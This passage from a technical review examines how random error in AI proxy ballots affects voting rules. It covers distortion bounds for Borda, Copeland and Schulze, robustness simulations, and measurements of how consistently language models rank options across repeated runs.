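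Such a method could protect a count against a batch of badly malfunctioning proxies, but it cannot distinguish a malfunction from an unusual opinion. If 5% of voters sincerely held a ranking far from everyone else's, their ballots would count as corruption under the algorithm's guarantee, and its accuracy would be measured against the ranking of the other 95%.

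## Proofs about whether noisy ballots still choose a good option

The proofs so far concern whether noise changes the result of an error-free count, which they treat as correct. A different test is distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best option's total welfare to the winner's.

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced the idea of distortion for voting among software agents, which usually assign each option an exact utility but submit only a ranking.

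Exact rankings can do very badly on this measure. Suppose 51 voters value X at 0.001 and Y at 0, while 49 value Y at 1 and X at 0. X wins under any majority rule with a total welfare of 0.051, while Y would have given 49. The ratio of Y's welfare to X's grows without limit as the 0.001 shrinks toward 0. Classical work limits this problem by assuming that each voter's utilities add up to 1. Even then, as Alipour and Goyal note, the distortion has no upper limit for Borda or for Copeland's method, which elects the option with the most pairwise wins. Plurality's distortion is limited for any given number of options and grows with the square of that number.

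### How noise can reveal strength of preference

A ranking doesn't show how strongly a voter prefers one option to another, but randomness can restore some of that information. In *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*, Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010) had each agent vote for one option at random, with probability equal to the agent's utility for it. An option's expected number of votes then equals its welfare. With m options and at least m² agents, the distortion of plurality approaches 1 as these numbers grow. Under any deterministic method of turning utilities into plurality votes, the distortion remains on the order of m².

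Plackett–Luce noise has a similar effect to their agents' deliberate randomising, because it flips close preferences more often than strong ones. Suppose 60 voters value X at 0.6 and Y at 0.5, while 40 value X at 0 and Y at 1. Total welfare is 36 for X and 70 for Y. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives these expected votes, with less noise at higher β.

| Noise | Correct ballots among the 60 | Correct ballots among the 40 | Expected votes, X to Y |
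|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 60 to 40 |
| β = 20 | 88.1% | almost 100% | 52.8 to 47.2 |
| β = 5 | 62.2% | 99.3% | 37.6 to 62.4 |
| β = 0.5 | 51.2% | 62.2% | 45.9 to 54.1 |

Y becomes the expected winner once β falls below about 16. This result depends on how strongly the 40 voters prefer Y, as well as on their number. If they preferred Y by only 0.1, X would still lead at β = 5, with 52.4 expected votes.

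When β is small, the expected margin is close to a direct measure of welfare. The curve is nearly straight around zero, with slope β/4, so adding up all the voters gives

expected margin of X over Y ≈ (β/2) × (welfare of X − welfare of Y)

At β = 0.5 this predicts a margin of −8.5 votes, and the exact figure is −8.3. That margin is small compared with the random variation in 100 noisy ballots, so X would still win about 17% of the time. At β = 5, X would win fewer than one count in a thousand. When β is small and ballots are very noisy, the number of voters needed for a reliable result is roughly proportional to 1/β².

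With less noise, the curve flattens out for strong preferences. At β = 5, a voter whose preference has strength 1 puts the right option first 99% of the time, and a voter with half that strength does so 92% of the time. On average, the two voters affect the count almost equally, so some distortion remains.

### Bounds for Borda, Copeland and simpler rules

Alipour and Goyal proved that with Plackett–Luce noise, utilities between 0 and 1 and a very large electorate, Borda and Copeland both have a distortion of at most

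β(1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

The bound doesn't depend on the number of options. It is 2.16 at β = 1, which guarantees that the winner provides at least 46% of the best possible welfare, and 5.07 at β = 5, which guarantees about 20%. For large β the bound is almost equal to β, so the guarantee disappears as the noise approaches zero.

The proof builds on Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, who studied the pairwise comparisons that companies use to train language models. Their main step compares two slopes. The curve that turns a utility difference into a probability is never steeper than β/4. Between differences of 0 and 1 its average slope is c = 1/(1 + e^−β) − 1/2. For a voter who values X at x and Y at y, it follows that

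Pr(X above Y) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)x − cy

If X gets at least half of the expected votes, the left-hand sides add up to zero or more, so Y's welfare is at most K = (β/4)/c times X's. This limits how much welfare a majority vote between two options can lose. K is exactly half of Alipour and Goyal's bound, and equals 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5.

With more than two options, a Copeland winner W may lose to the best option B, but then W beats some option Y that beats B. Applying the two-option bound twice gives a bound of K². Alipour and Goyal improved this to 2K by considering two cases. If Y has at least half of B's welfare, W has at least 1/K of Y's welfare and therefore at least 1/(2K) of B's. If Y has less than half, Y's win over B implies that an option with zero welfare would lose to Y by a clear margin. Since W beats Y, W must have at least 1/(2K) of B's welfare to make up that margin. Their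 proof for Borda applies similar inequalities to all the rivals at once.

Gölz and colleagues had already proved a bound of K² for Borda. Alipour and Goyal present their bound as an improvement, and it is tighter when β is above about 3.8. On noisier ballots, where β is lower, the older bound is tighter.

| Bound on distortion | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| K (majority vote between two options) | 1.08 | 2.53 |
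| K² (Gölz and colleagues, for Borda) | 1.17 | 6.42 |
| 2K (Alipour and Goyal, for Borda and Copeland) | 2.16 | 5.07 |

Little improvement is possible at high β, because in some electorates each rule has a distortion close to β. Gölz and colleagues also showed that with a long list of options, no rule can guarantee a distortion better than K unless it is fairly likely to elect an option that loses every pairwise comparison. In their example, a small minority values one option at 1 while everyone else slightly prefers all the others. The group sizes make every comparison an expected tie, although the minority's option has K times the welfare of any rival. The maximal lotteries rule achieves K exactly. It draws the winner at random, with probabilities such that no other lottery would beat it on average in pairwise votes.

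Rules that use only first choices do much worse. Suppose there are 100 options and β = 5, just over 2% of voters value W at 1 and the rest at 0, and the other voters value everything except W at 1. The large group splits its first choices among 99 options, which each get slightly under 1% of first places. W gets about 1.2% and wins under plurality, although any other option has about 49 times its welfare. Random dictator, which draws one ballot and elects its first choice, can have a distortion almost as large as the number of options. It may elect one small group's favourite over a compromise that everyone likes nearly as much as their own first choice.

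*Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) had earlier found a similar change in the ranking of the rules. It places voters and options in a common space and compares the voters' total distance to the winner with their total distance to the best option. Without noise, the worst-case ratio of these totals is 5 for Copeland and only 3 for random dictator, which is odd because random dictator uses so little information. In the paper's Plackett–Luce model, an option's strength falls with a power θ of its distance, so a larger θ means less noise. At θ = 2, Copeland's ratio is at most 2, while random dictator's is at least 6 with 101 options and keeps growing as options are added. Borda's ratio stays bounded for θ up to 2, but grows with the number of options for larger θ. Copeland therefore has a clear advantage over Borda when outcomes are measured by distance,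 but no advantage when utilities can take any value between 0 and 1.

Alipour and Goyal point out a weakness in the utility version. Voters compare options by the difference in utility, but distortion is a ratio. If everyone values B at 0.1 and W at 0.01, W still gets 39% of the votes at β = 5, even though B is worth ten times as much. Large distortions can therefore come from elections in which the result makes little difference to anyone's utility.

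### What follows for Schulze

Neither Alipour and Goyal nor Gölz and colleagues state a bound for the Schulze method, but their lemmas imply one when the expected noisy majorities produce a Condorcet winner. That option either is the best option or beats it, so the two-option bound applies and Schulze's winner has at least 1/K of the best possible welfare.

When the majorities form a cycle, the Schulze winner W may lose to the best option B, but a chain of majorities must lead from W back to B. With three options, this chain can pass through only one other option, as in the Copeland proof, so the bound of 2K still applies. With more options, the chain may have many links, and each additional link weakens the guarantee, so this argument gives no single bound that holds for any number of options.

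Results without noise suggest that the gap matters. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) showed that Schulze's worst-case distance ratio is at least 5, the same as Copeland's. *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality* (2019) proved that Schulze's ratio grows with the square root of the number of options, while Copeland's stays at 5. Noise may remove this difference, but it would be a mistake to assume that Schulze has Copeland's guarantee.

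Alipour and Goyal do have a negative result about rounding the margins to a fixed precision before counting. Any deterministic rule that uses only the rounded margins has a distortion of at least about 5β/8 when β is large. Their example is a three-way cycle in which all the margins round to the same value, so the rounded margins don't show which of the three options is the bad one.

### The reversed majority in Election 1

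In Election 1, Mallows noise reversed A's majority over B. That reversal was an error if the result is judged by agreement with the true majority, but it raised total welfare from 55 to 94.5 under the utilities assumed earlier.

The gain depended entirely on those utilities. Other utilities fit the same rankings, and Mallows noise is the same for all of them. In the second row below, A's supporters care a great deal about A, while B's supporters would be fairly happy with any option.

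| Utilities of the 55 (A, B, C) | Utilities of the 45 (A, B, C) | Welfare of A and B | Mallows winner, φ = 0.25 | Plackett–Luce winner, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 55 and 94.5 | B | B |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 91 and 50.5 | B | A |

These are the expected Condorcet winners, and so also the expected Schulze winners. In the second case, the reversal under Mallows noise is an error on both tests, since it lowers welfare from 91 to 50.5. Under Plackett–Luce noise, the better option wins in both cases. This noise also corrects Borda, which elects B on the exact ballots whatever the utilities are. In the second case, the expected Borda totals under this noise are 138 for A and 96 for B.

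Goyal and Sarmasarkar excluded the Mallows model from their analysis because it ignores how far each option is from the voter. So a majority reversed by noise is evidence of a welfare gain only if the noise depends on how strong the voters' preferences are.

### Whether the argument applies to AI proxies

AI proxies suit the theory better than human voters do in one respect, because an operator can run them many times. Gölz and colleagues note that many noisy comparisons from the same person would reveal that person's utilities, up to a constant, and would allow a distortion of 1. To use this information, the operator would have to keep the share of each proxy's runs that favoured each option, because taking only the majority would discard it. In the example with 60 and 40 voters, taking the majority would restore the 60–40 result and elect X, which has about half of Y's welfare.

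However, a few runs are not enough to distinguish moderately strong preferences from very strong ones. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) sampled four choices per prompt from a model that simulated users. All four agreed on 73% to 79% of prompts, and the method gave all of these prompts the same estimated probability of about 0.9.

The bigger problem is that the proofs assume the person's own utilities determine how often each pair flips, with the same β for everyone, whereas a language model's variation depends on what the prompt contains. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic survey respondents from the recorded attributes of real people. The synthetic answers correlated with those of the matched individuals at only 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. When they repeated the questions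 with GPT-5-mini, the variation between runs was 12% of the human variation that the profile left unexplained. Two people with the same profile get the same distribution of answers, even if one cares far more about the issue.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, used profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees to test fourteen models that return a probability for each point on a rating scale. Every model's forecasts of the employees' answers were less accurate than forecasts based on how often other respondents gave each answer. Better models might not help much, because a regression on the same profile fields improved on the frequency-based forecasts by only 1.0%. Both studies used survey questions and profiles with fairly little detail, so a proxy given many of a person's own choices could do better.

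Plackett–Luce may also misrepresent how choice probabilities relate to each other. It implies that if a language model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it picks A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In seven open-weight models, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found violations of this condition that no single set of utilities with independent noise could explain. A mixture of several rankings often fitted better. However, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that a single fitted set of utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices across seven models. These findings are compatible, since a fitted set of utilities can predict which option usually wins and still give the wrong probabilities. The welfare argument depends on the probabilities.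 Both papers studied language models' own preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about proxies.

Asking a proxy how sure it is might not solve the problem. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), a model judged dice whose true bias the researchers knew, and its stated confidence did not predict its error.

If missing information causes the noise, the errors can instead favour the option with lower welfare. Take the 60 voters who slightly prefer X and the 40 who strongly prefer Y. Suppose the 60 have told their proxies a lot about themselves, so that 95% of their ballots are correct, while the 40 have said little and only 60% of theirs are correct. X would then get 73 votes on average, up from 60 without errors, although Y would nearly double total welfare. The noise would favour the option with higher welfare only if people with strong preferences also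 gave their proxies clearer evidence of them.

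## Simulations that add random error to ballots

Simulations estimate how often random error changes the winner in elections of ordinary size, while the proofs cover very large or specially constructed elections. The researcher treats an election's ballots as the true preferences, changes them at random and counts them again. After a few hundred recounts, each with new random errors, the share that the original winner still wins is a fair estimate of the chance that errors of that size leave the result unchanged. Repeating the process with more noise or a different counting rule shows when the original winner starts to lose.

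In *On the Robustness of Winners*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2020) proved that calculating the winner's chances exactly is computationally hard under both Borda and plurality. Because the exact calculation would take too long in most elections, they sampled 500 randomly altered versions of each election at each noise level. With that many samples, an estimate has less than a 0.1% chance of being off by more than ten percentage points.

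Some simulations draw a replacement for each ballot from a Mallows model centred on it. Others make a fixed number of swaps between neighbouring options, spread at random over all the ballots. The choice of method made little difference in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022), which applied both to 800 artificial elections under five counting rules. The two measures of the winner's safety had correlations of 0.98 or more.

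The share of pairs in the wrong order measures the noise from both methods on the same scale. A random ranking gets 50% of pairs wrong on average. A proxy that predicts 90% of comparisons correctly, as in the food-donation project, gets 10% wrong. With ten options, a 10% error rate corresponds to a φ of about 0.36, and the φ of 0.25 in the earlier examples corresponds to an error rate of about 6%.

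### Borda with 100 voters and 40 options

Kahng and colleagues tested their guarantee for Borda on 100 voters and 40 options. They drew each voter's true ranking from a Mallows model around one common ranking, then drew noisy ballots around each true ranking with the same parameter φ. For every pair of options, they recorded how often the noisy Borda count reversed the true order, and they grouped the pairs by the gap between their average true scores. They repeated this for nine values of φ from 0.1 to 0.9.

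Up to φ = 0.3, no pair flipped. At higher values some did, but the error rate fell quickly as the score gap grew. Drawing 30% or 50% of the true ballots from around the opposite ranking produced a similar pattern. These results are far better than the theorem guarantees for options with similar scores.

The test is easier than it looks, though, because a low φ makes the voters nearly unanimous as well as making the proxies accurate. At φ = 0.3, neighbouring options in the middle of the list are about one place apart on the average true ballot, so the better one leads by about 100 points over 100 voters. Donors, volunteers and recipients may well disagree more than these simulated voters about who should get the food.

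The simulation by Kahng and colleagues supports using Borda in such electorates, but it gives no reason to prefer Borda to Schulze there, because it did not test any majority rule. Schulze would probably have done well too, since majority rules are also reliable when every voter's ranking comes from one common source.

### Borda, plurality and Copeland under random swaps

In their 2020 paper, Boehmer and colleagues used 800 artificial elections, each with ten options and 100 voters. In some, the rankings were purely random, and in some they clustered around a central ranking. In others, voters and options were points in a space, and each voter preferred the nearer options. For each election, they found the 50%-winner threshold, the lowest tested noise level at which the original winner wins fewer than half of the recounts, so a high threshold means the winner is safe.

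Borda winners usually had higher thresholds than plurality winners. The most common Borda threshold was 45% of pairs in the wrong order, which is close to pure chance, while plurality thresholds were spread much more evenly from low to high. A plurality winner has the most first places to lose, and a rival who is second on many ballots can overtake it after a few swaps. In one election, the option that started seventh under plurality became the most likely winner once about 10% of pairs were wrong. Under Borda, a swap can usually help an option about as easily as hurt it. Raising the number of options from 5 to 20 made plurality winners much easier to displace but had a far weaker effect on Borda winners.

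A Borda lead was a useful guide only when it was large. The highest possible score in these elections is 900 points.

- Winners who led by more than 50 points were very safe.
- With a lead of around 20 points, the winner's chances could drop noticeably at low noise. In the example that Boehmer and colleagues plot, the runner-up had a real chance with 2.5% of pairs wrong, but the original winner kept a better than even chance up to 20%.
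- Leads below 10 points could mean almost anything. In two such elections another option became the most likely winner at 1.25%, the lowest level tested, while in a third the original winner kept a better than even chance up to 30%.

A lead of 50 points among 100 voters is only half a point per voter, so Borda is much safer in practice than its worst-case guarantee suggests. But surviving 50% of recounts is a weak standard. An operator would hardly accept a winner who survives 51% of them, and a high error threshold can hide losses that occur at lower error rates.

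Formula 1 provides real examples, because each race ranks drivers as a ballot ranks candidates, and the season's points work much like a Borda count that favours the top places. Boehmer and colleagues (2022) added random swaps to the results of 38 seasons. The 2014 champion won by 42 points and had a threshold of about 22%, yet lost the title in a tenth of the recounts with only 2% of pairs of drivers in the wrong order. The 2007 champion lost the title in 22% of recounts with an average of five random swaps across the whole season.

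The 1994 season shows why a narrow winner may be more likely to lose than the runner-up. The champion won eight races, came second in two, and led by one point. Ten of the twelve possible swaps involving him would have reduced his points, and only two would have increased them. The same pull towards the middle biases Mallows noise against options with many first places.

Most political results withstood more random error. Boehmer and colleagues treated each constituency as a voter that ranks the parties, and counted only first places. Across council elections in Polish cities, the average threshold was 39%. The British general election of February 1974 was an exception. Labour won 301 seats to the Conservatives' 297, and the threshold was 3.5%.

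The 2022 paper also compares Copeland's method, Borda, Bucklin, plurality and the single transferable vote (STV) on artificial elections with ten options and 100 voters. Bucklin adds lower rankings to the count until some option has majority support, while STV repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. When the ballots came from a single Mallows source, Copeland and Borda had the safest winners, followed by Bucklin, STV and plurality. The gap was widest when the true ballots were completely random. On average, Copeland, Borda and Bucklin winners then kept an even chance of winning until about 20% of pairs of options were in the wrong order, compared with about 10% for plurality and STV.

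None of these experiments tested the Schulze method. Copeland is the nearest substitute, because both rules elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The Copeland results therefore apply to Schulze in every recount with a Condorcet winner. In the other recounts, the two rules can elect different options, and the simulations don't show how often Schulze would keep its winner.

### The divided electorates that these comparisons leave out

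Copeland did well despite the failure theorem for majority rules because the simulated electorates differ from those in the theorem. Boehmer and colleagues created opposed camps by reversing 30% or 50% of the ballots, which made the two camps mirror images. Each pair of options is therefore typically as far apart for one camp as for the other, so the noise affects both camps equally.

Suppose 55 voters rank A>B>C and 45 rank C>B>A. Everyone places A and B next to each other, so at φ = 0.25 both camps' proxies reverse that pair 20% of the time. A's expected margin over B shrinks from 10 to 6, and its expected margin over C from 10 to 8.3, so A remains the expected Condorcet winner. In Election 1, where only A's supporters placed the two options next to each other, the same noise turned a margin of 10 into an expected deficit of 4.3.

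Kahng and colleagues also used opposite rankings to create disagreement, so their simulation has the same limitation. The 800 elections in the 2020 paper are more varied, but the paper reports only a comparison of Borda and plurality on them. The published comparisons therefore don't show how often noise would unseat a Condorcet winner whom one camp strongly favors and the other ranks last.

A rule's stability can be misleading even when the electorate consists of two exactly opposed camps of almost equal size. STV then becomes a contest between the two camps' favourites, which are at opposite ends of every ballot, so noise seldom changes the winner. Copeland's winner is more fragile because an option ranked directly beside it can overtake it. Boehmer and colleagues see this fragility as an advantage, since a handful of voters decided the election in the first place.

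The simulations are limited because they use the same noise level for every voter, make errors independent between ballots and treat every neighbouring pair as equally easy to swap. Boehmer and colleagues suggest that in Formula 1, drivers who finished far apart in time should be less likely to change places. Similarly, a proxy should confuse two proposals its voter likes almost equally more often than a favourite and a tolerable second choice. Researchers can measure these patterns by querying real models repeatedly, instead of assuming them as they must in a simulation.

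### Committees and repeated decisions

Borda is also stable in elections with several winners. In *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules*, Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2017) took elections with ten options, 50 voters and three seats, and swapped random pairs of neighbouring options on the ballots until the elected committee changed. They ran 200 simulations for each type of electorate, including one based on real rankings of sushi. The most stable rule was k-Borda, which fills k seats with the options that have the highest Borda totals. The corresponding version of Copeland came second, and rules designed to produce proportional or diverse committees elected a different committee after fewer swaps.

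Bredereck and colleagues also proved that one swap on one ballot can replace at most one committee member under k-Borda and k-Copeland, but can replace the whole committee under STV. It can also do so under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which tries to give every voter at least one highly ranked member. An operator who wants minorities to win seats may still choose STV or Chamberlin–Courant, but should expect random error to change the result more often.

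Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, simulated 50 rounds of voting in which 20 voters each approved some of five options. Three of the four counting rules took earlier rounds into account so that a minority would sometimes win. When a voter was absent, a model fitted to that person's past approvals voted instead. In most respects, these delegates brought fairness close to its level under full attendance, as long as no more than about half of the voters were absent.

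Shah and colleagues then made the voters' own approvals noisier. Influence became more unequal, and the longest time any voter waited for an acceptable result increased. The delegates' results also differed slightly more often from those of full turnout or of a vote without the absentees. Shah and colleagues attribute the loss of fairness to weaker agreement within each group, which makes it harder to satisfy many voters at once.

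This is only indirect evidence about random error in proxies, because the noise was in the people whose approvals were used to train the delegates. A fitted delegate returns the same approvals each time it sees the same options, so a mistake it learned from noisy approvals is systematic error, at least until someone refits the model. The experiment also used approval ballots and did not test Condorcet, Schulze or Borda.

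### How often Schulze and Borda disagree in real elections

How often Schulze and Borda elect different options depends largely on how often a Condorcet winner exists and how often Borda elects it.

*BallotRank* (2026) reports figures for online polls and political elections. Boehmer and Schaar (2023) collected real rankings from other sources, mainly sports results, music charts and statistical indicators, in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*. They drew 500 elections with 15 options and 30 voters from each of 12 sources. The last row of the table gives the figure for artificial elections from *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) for comparison.

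| Type of election | Number | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Sports, charts and indicators | 6,000 | 86% |
| Polls on a free online voting service | 22,309 | 73.6% |
| Artificial elections, 100 options and 100 voters | 480 | 55% |

Cycles at the top are therefore very rare in political elections but fairly common elsewhere. Artificial elections have a Condorcet winner less often partly because they have 100 options, and a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of options grows. Even so, an operator should not use these elections to estimate how often Schulze must resolve a cycle in a public vote.

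In Boehmer and Schaar's data, Borda elected the Condorcet winner in 88% of the elections that had one. Schulze always elects that winner, so the two rules agreed in about 76% of all the elections and disagreed in about 10%. The remaining 14% had no Condorcet winner, and most pairs of counting rules agreed much less often in those elections, although Borda and Copeland still regularly chose the same option.

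The results behind these averages differ widely between sources. Only 37% of the elections based on city rankings had a Condorcet winner, and in Formula 1 data Borda elected the Condorcet winner 77% of the time. Boehmer and Schaar cite earlier studies in which various rules elected the Condorcet winner at least 95% of the time, but nearly all the earlier work used elections with three to five options, so 10% may well overestimate disagreement in a vote on a few proposals.

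In 8% of the elections, the best-placed option lost no pairwise comparison but tied at least one. With 30 voters, misranking one pair on one ballot can turn a tie into a win or a defeat. Random error can therefore affect a small panel of proxies even when the voters' true preferences contain no cycle.

### Choosing a rule by the consistency of its results

An operator could also use the ballots to choose the voting rule. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) propose choosing the rule whose results would change least if the whole process were repeated. Since there is usually only one set of ballots, they simulate a repetition by splitting that set.

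1. Split the voters into two groups at random.
2. Apply each candidate rule to both groups and count the pairs of options on which the two resulting rankings disagree. A tie counts as half a disagreement.
3. Repeat this with new splits and choose the rule with the lowest average disagreement.

The voting rules under consideration must treat all options alike. Otherwise, a rule that ignored the ballots and always returned the same ranking would be perfectly consistent.

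Berker and colleagues first tried the method on artificial ballots generated from one true ranking. With Mallows noise, the most consistent rule was Kemeny, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the ballots on the fewest pairs. With Plackett–Luce noise, it was a rule that fits the Plackett–Luce model to the ballots. In both cases, the most consistent rule also came closest to the true ranking.

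No single rule was the most consistent across all the real data. When reviewers ranked proposals for observing time on a large radio telescope, Borda was among the most consistent rules and Kemeny did notably worse, although the search for each Kemeny ranking was limited to 15 minutes. In 21 of 25 American city elections, at least one rule gave the same ranking for both halves of the ballots in every split, but it was not always the same rule.

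When AI proxies vote, two random halves of the electorate can produce different results because they contain different voters or because their proxies made different errors. To measure only the random error, an operator could run every voter's proxy twice and compare each voting rule's results on the two full sets of ballots.

When a method chooses the voting rule after seeing the ballots, ranking an option higher can hurt that option, because the changed ballot may lead the method to choose a different rule. Berker and colleagues prove that this can happen even if none of the rules it chooses from has this defect on its own, though it was typically rare in their experiments.

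A more serious problem is that a rule can be consistently wrong. In Election 1 with 10,000 voters and φ = 0.25, Schulze would elect B from almost every set of noisy ballots, although the true ballots elect A. Two runs of the proxies would almost always agree on the winner, so Schulze would look like an excellent choice. The test misses systematic error in the same way.

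## Experiments that ask a model for the same ranking repeatedly

To measure a model's random error, researchers send it the same request several times and compare the answers.

### Repeated full rankings

In *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026) asked nine language models to rank five possible responses to each of seven everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about a colleague's spreadsheet error. Each model completed the questionnaire three to six times, with the responses in a random order. On average, two runs of the same model put 90.3% of the pairs of responses in the same order.

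The last column of the table below converts each score into the φ of a Mallows model for five options. If each run orders a pair of options wrongly with probability e, two runs disagree on that pair with probability 2e(1 − e). In a Mallows model, e depends on φ and on how far apart the two options are in the central ranking, so φ can be calculated from the average disagreement across pairs.

| Model family | Runs | Pairs in the same order | Equivalent φ |
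|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 96.2% | 0.05 |
| Gemini | 5 | 94.3% | 0.07 |
| Grok | 4 | 93.6% | 0.08 |
| Qwen | 5 | 91.4% | 0.11 |
| GPT | 5 | 91.2% | 0.11 |
| Llama | 6 | 87.3% | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 86.9% | 0.17 |
| Mistral | 6 | 86.0% | 0.18 |
| MiniMax | 6 | 85.7% | 0.19 |

In Election 1, where 55 voters rank A>B>C and 45 rank B>C>A, Mallows noise makes B the expected Condorcet winner once φ exceeds about 0.127. Five of these models are below that level and four are above it, so the choice of model could decide such an election. But the scores come from few runs, and the models ranked the responses by how ethical they were, not on behalf of a voter.

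Rankings built from scores can be much less stable. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), models scored how important various personal attributes were for each of 20 survey questions, and the researchers ranked the attributes by score. Average agreement between runs was only 0.25 to 0.5 on Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Llama-3.3-70B reproduced its ranking almost perfectly for some questions and poorly for others, while the smaller models were unstable on every question.

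### Repeated comparisons, temperature and wording

Answers about single pairs are fairly repeatable. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) asked 12 open-weight models which argument was better in each of 13,952 pairs, with ties allowed. They ran every pair three times at temperature 1, and answers varied between runs on at most 7.75% of pairs. When one of the three answers differs from the other two, two of the three comparisons between runs disagree, so any two runs agreed on about 95% of pairs on average, as long as few pairs received three different answers.

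This stability is weak evidence of accuracy. Smaller models repeated their answers more often but were less accurate, and even the best model, Llama-70B, matched the human answer on only 53% of pairs, compared with 36% for random answers. A model that always chose the second argument in a pair would be perfectly repeatable. Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B tended to choose the second argument, and their rankings had almost no correlation with the human ones.

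*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports similar stability at temperature 0. Twelve models judged the same material five times with each of three types of prompt, and the lowest agreement was 95.54%. Agreement differed by at most 0.37% between the types of prompt, so the choice of prompt hardly affected the amount of random error. The different prompts may still have produced different answers.

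The two studies used different tasks and models, so they can't show what temperature does. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) tested its effect more directly in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. Their simulated survey respondents had opinions on unrelated issues that were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as those of real people. Raising the temperature, asking for diverse answers and adding life stories all weakened these correlations, but mainly by adding random error. With Qwen, the reliability of answers over ten days fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level. When they forced the answers to be consistent, the gains disappeared. A higher temperature therefore makes simulated people more varied without making them much more like real individuals.

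*Stable Personas* (2026) repeated questionnaires in separate conversations with models playing assigned personas. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports, the wording of the prompt for less than 1%, and differences between otherwise identical conversations for 6.8%. The persona's share is high partly because the personas were designed to differ, with low, moderate and high intensities. Among voters with similar views, the same random error would be a larger share of the variance.

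### Reversed option order

Another test shows the model the same two options in both orders. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) ran this test on proxies for real people, giving each model a person's demographic characteristics and two policy proposals. The paper's consistency rate is the share of pairs for which the model chose the same proposal in both orders. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Falcon 7B generally exceeded 70%, although the other models predicted people's choices about as accurately. All of these models are now old.

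Random error can produce a low consistency rate even when the order of the options has no effect. For example, if a proxy chooses A in 80% of runs whichever option comes first, and the operator asks once in each order, the two answers will conflict 32% of the time. To separate order effects from random error, the operator needs several runs in each order.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge answers that AI systems had given to the same instruction. For each instruction, each judge compared every pair among three systems. The researchers queried each order of the two answers twice. Reversing the order changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences for over 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was considerably more consistent, especially when one system was much better than the other.

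### How to count intransitive answers

Three pairwise answers that form a circle are called a circular triad. Suppose a proxy compares five options in all ten pairs, and its answers fit the ranking A>B>C>D>E except that it prefers D to A.

| Option | Beats | Wins | Pairs of options it beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, E | 3 | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 | 3 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | A, E | 2 | 1 |
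| E | none | 0 | 0 |

In a triple without a circle, exactly one option beats both of the others. Adding up the last column therefore counts the triples without a circle, and here the total is 8. Five options form ten triples, so the other two are circular. They are A>B>D>A and A>C>D>A. In general, if option i has s_i wins among n options,

circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) use a classical score based on this count, the coefficient of consistency ζ. It equals 1 minus the ratio of circular triads to the largest number possible with n options, which is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. Five options can form at most five circular triads, so this proxy's ζ is 0.6. If the proxy tossed a coin for every pair, a quarter of all triples would be circular on average.

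The count misses some errors completely. If the proxy's one error had been to prefer B to A instead of D to A, its answers would fit the ranking B>A>C>D>E and contain no circular triads. Reversing the preference between two options that are d places apart in an otherwise perfect ranking creates d − 1 circular triads, so reversing it between neighbours creates none.

Some studies use a different measure, so their figures are not interchangeable with these. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report non-transitivity of 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, meaning the share of options that belong to a group in which a chain of preferences leads from every option to every other. If seven options are ranked consistently except that the last beats the first, all seven belong to such a group, but only 5 of the 35 triples are circular. Yu and colleagues also recorded a tie whenever reversing the order in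 which two options were presented changed the answer, and these ties can create more such groups.

### Triage rankings and summary judges

Pokharel and colleagues tested three small open models on decisions about scarce help. The models compared pairs of households seeking homeless services in St. Louis, and pairs of patients arriving at an emergency department. Each of the four datasets contained 325 to 698 cases. The temperature was 0.1, and each run used a random 40% of the possible pairs.

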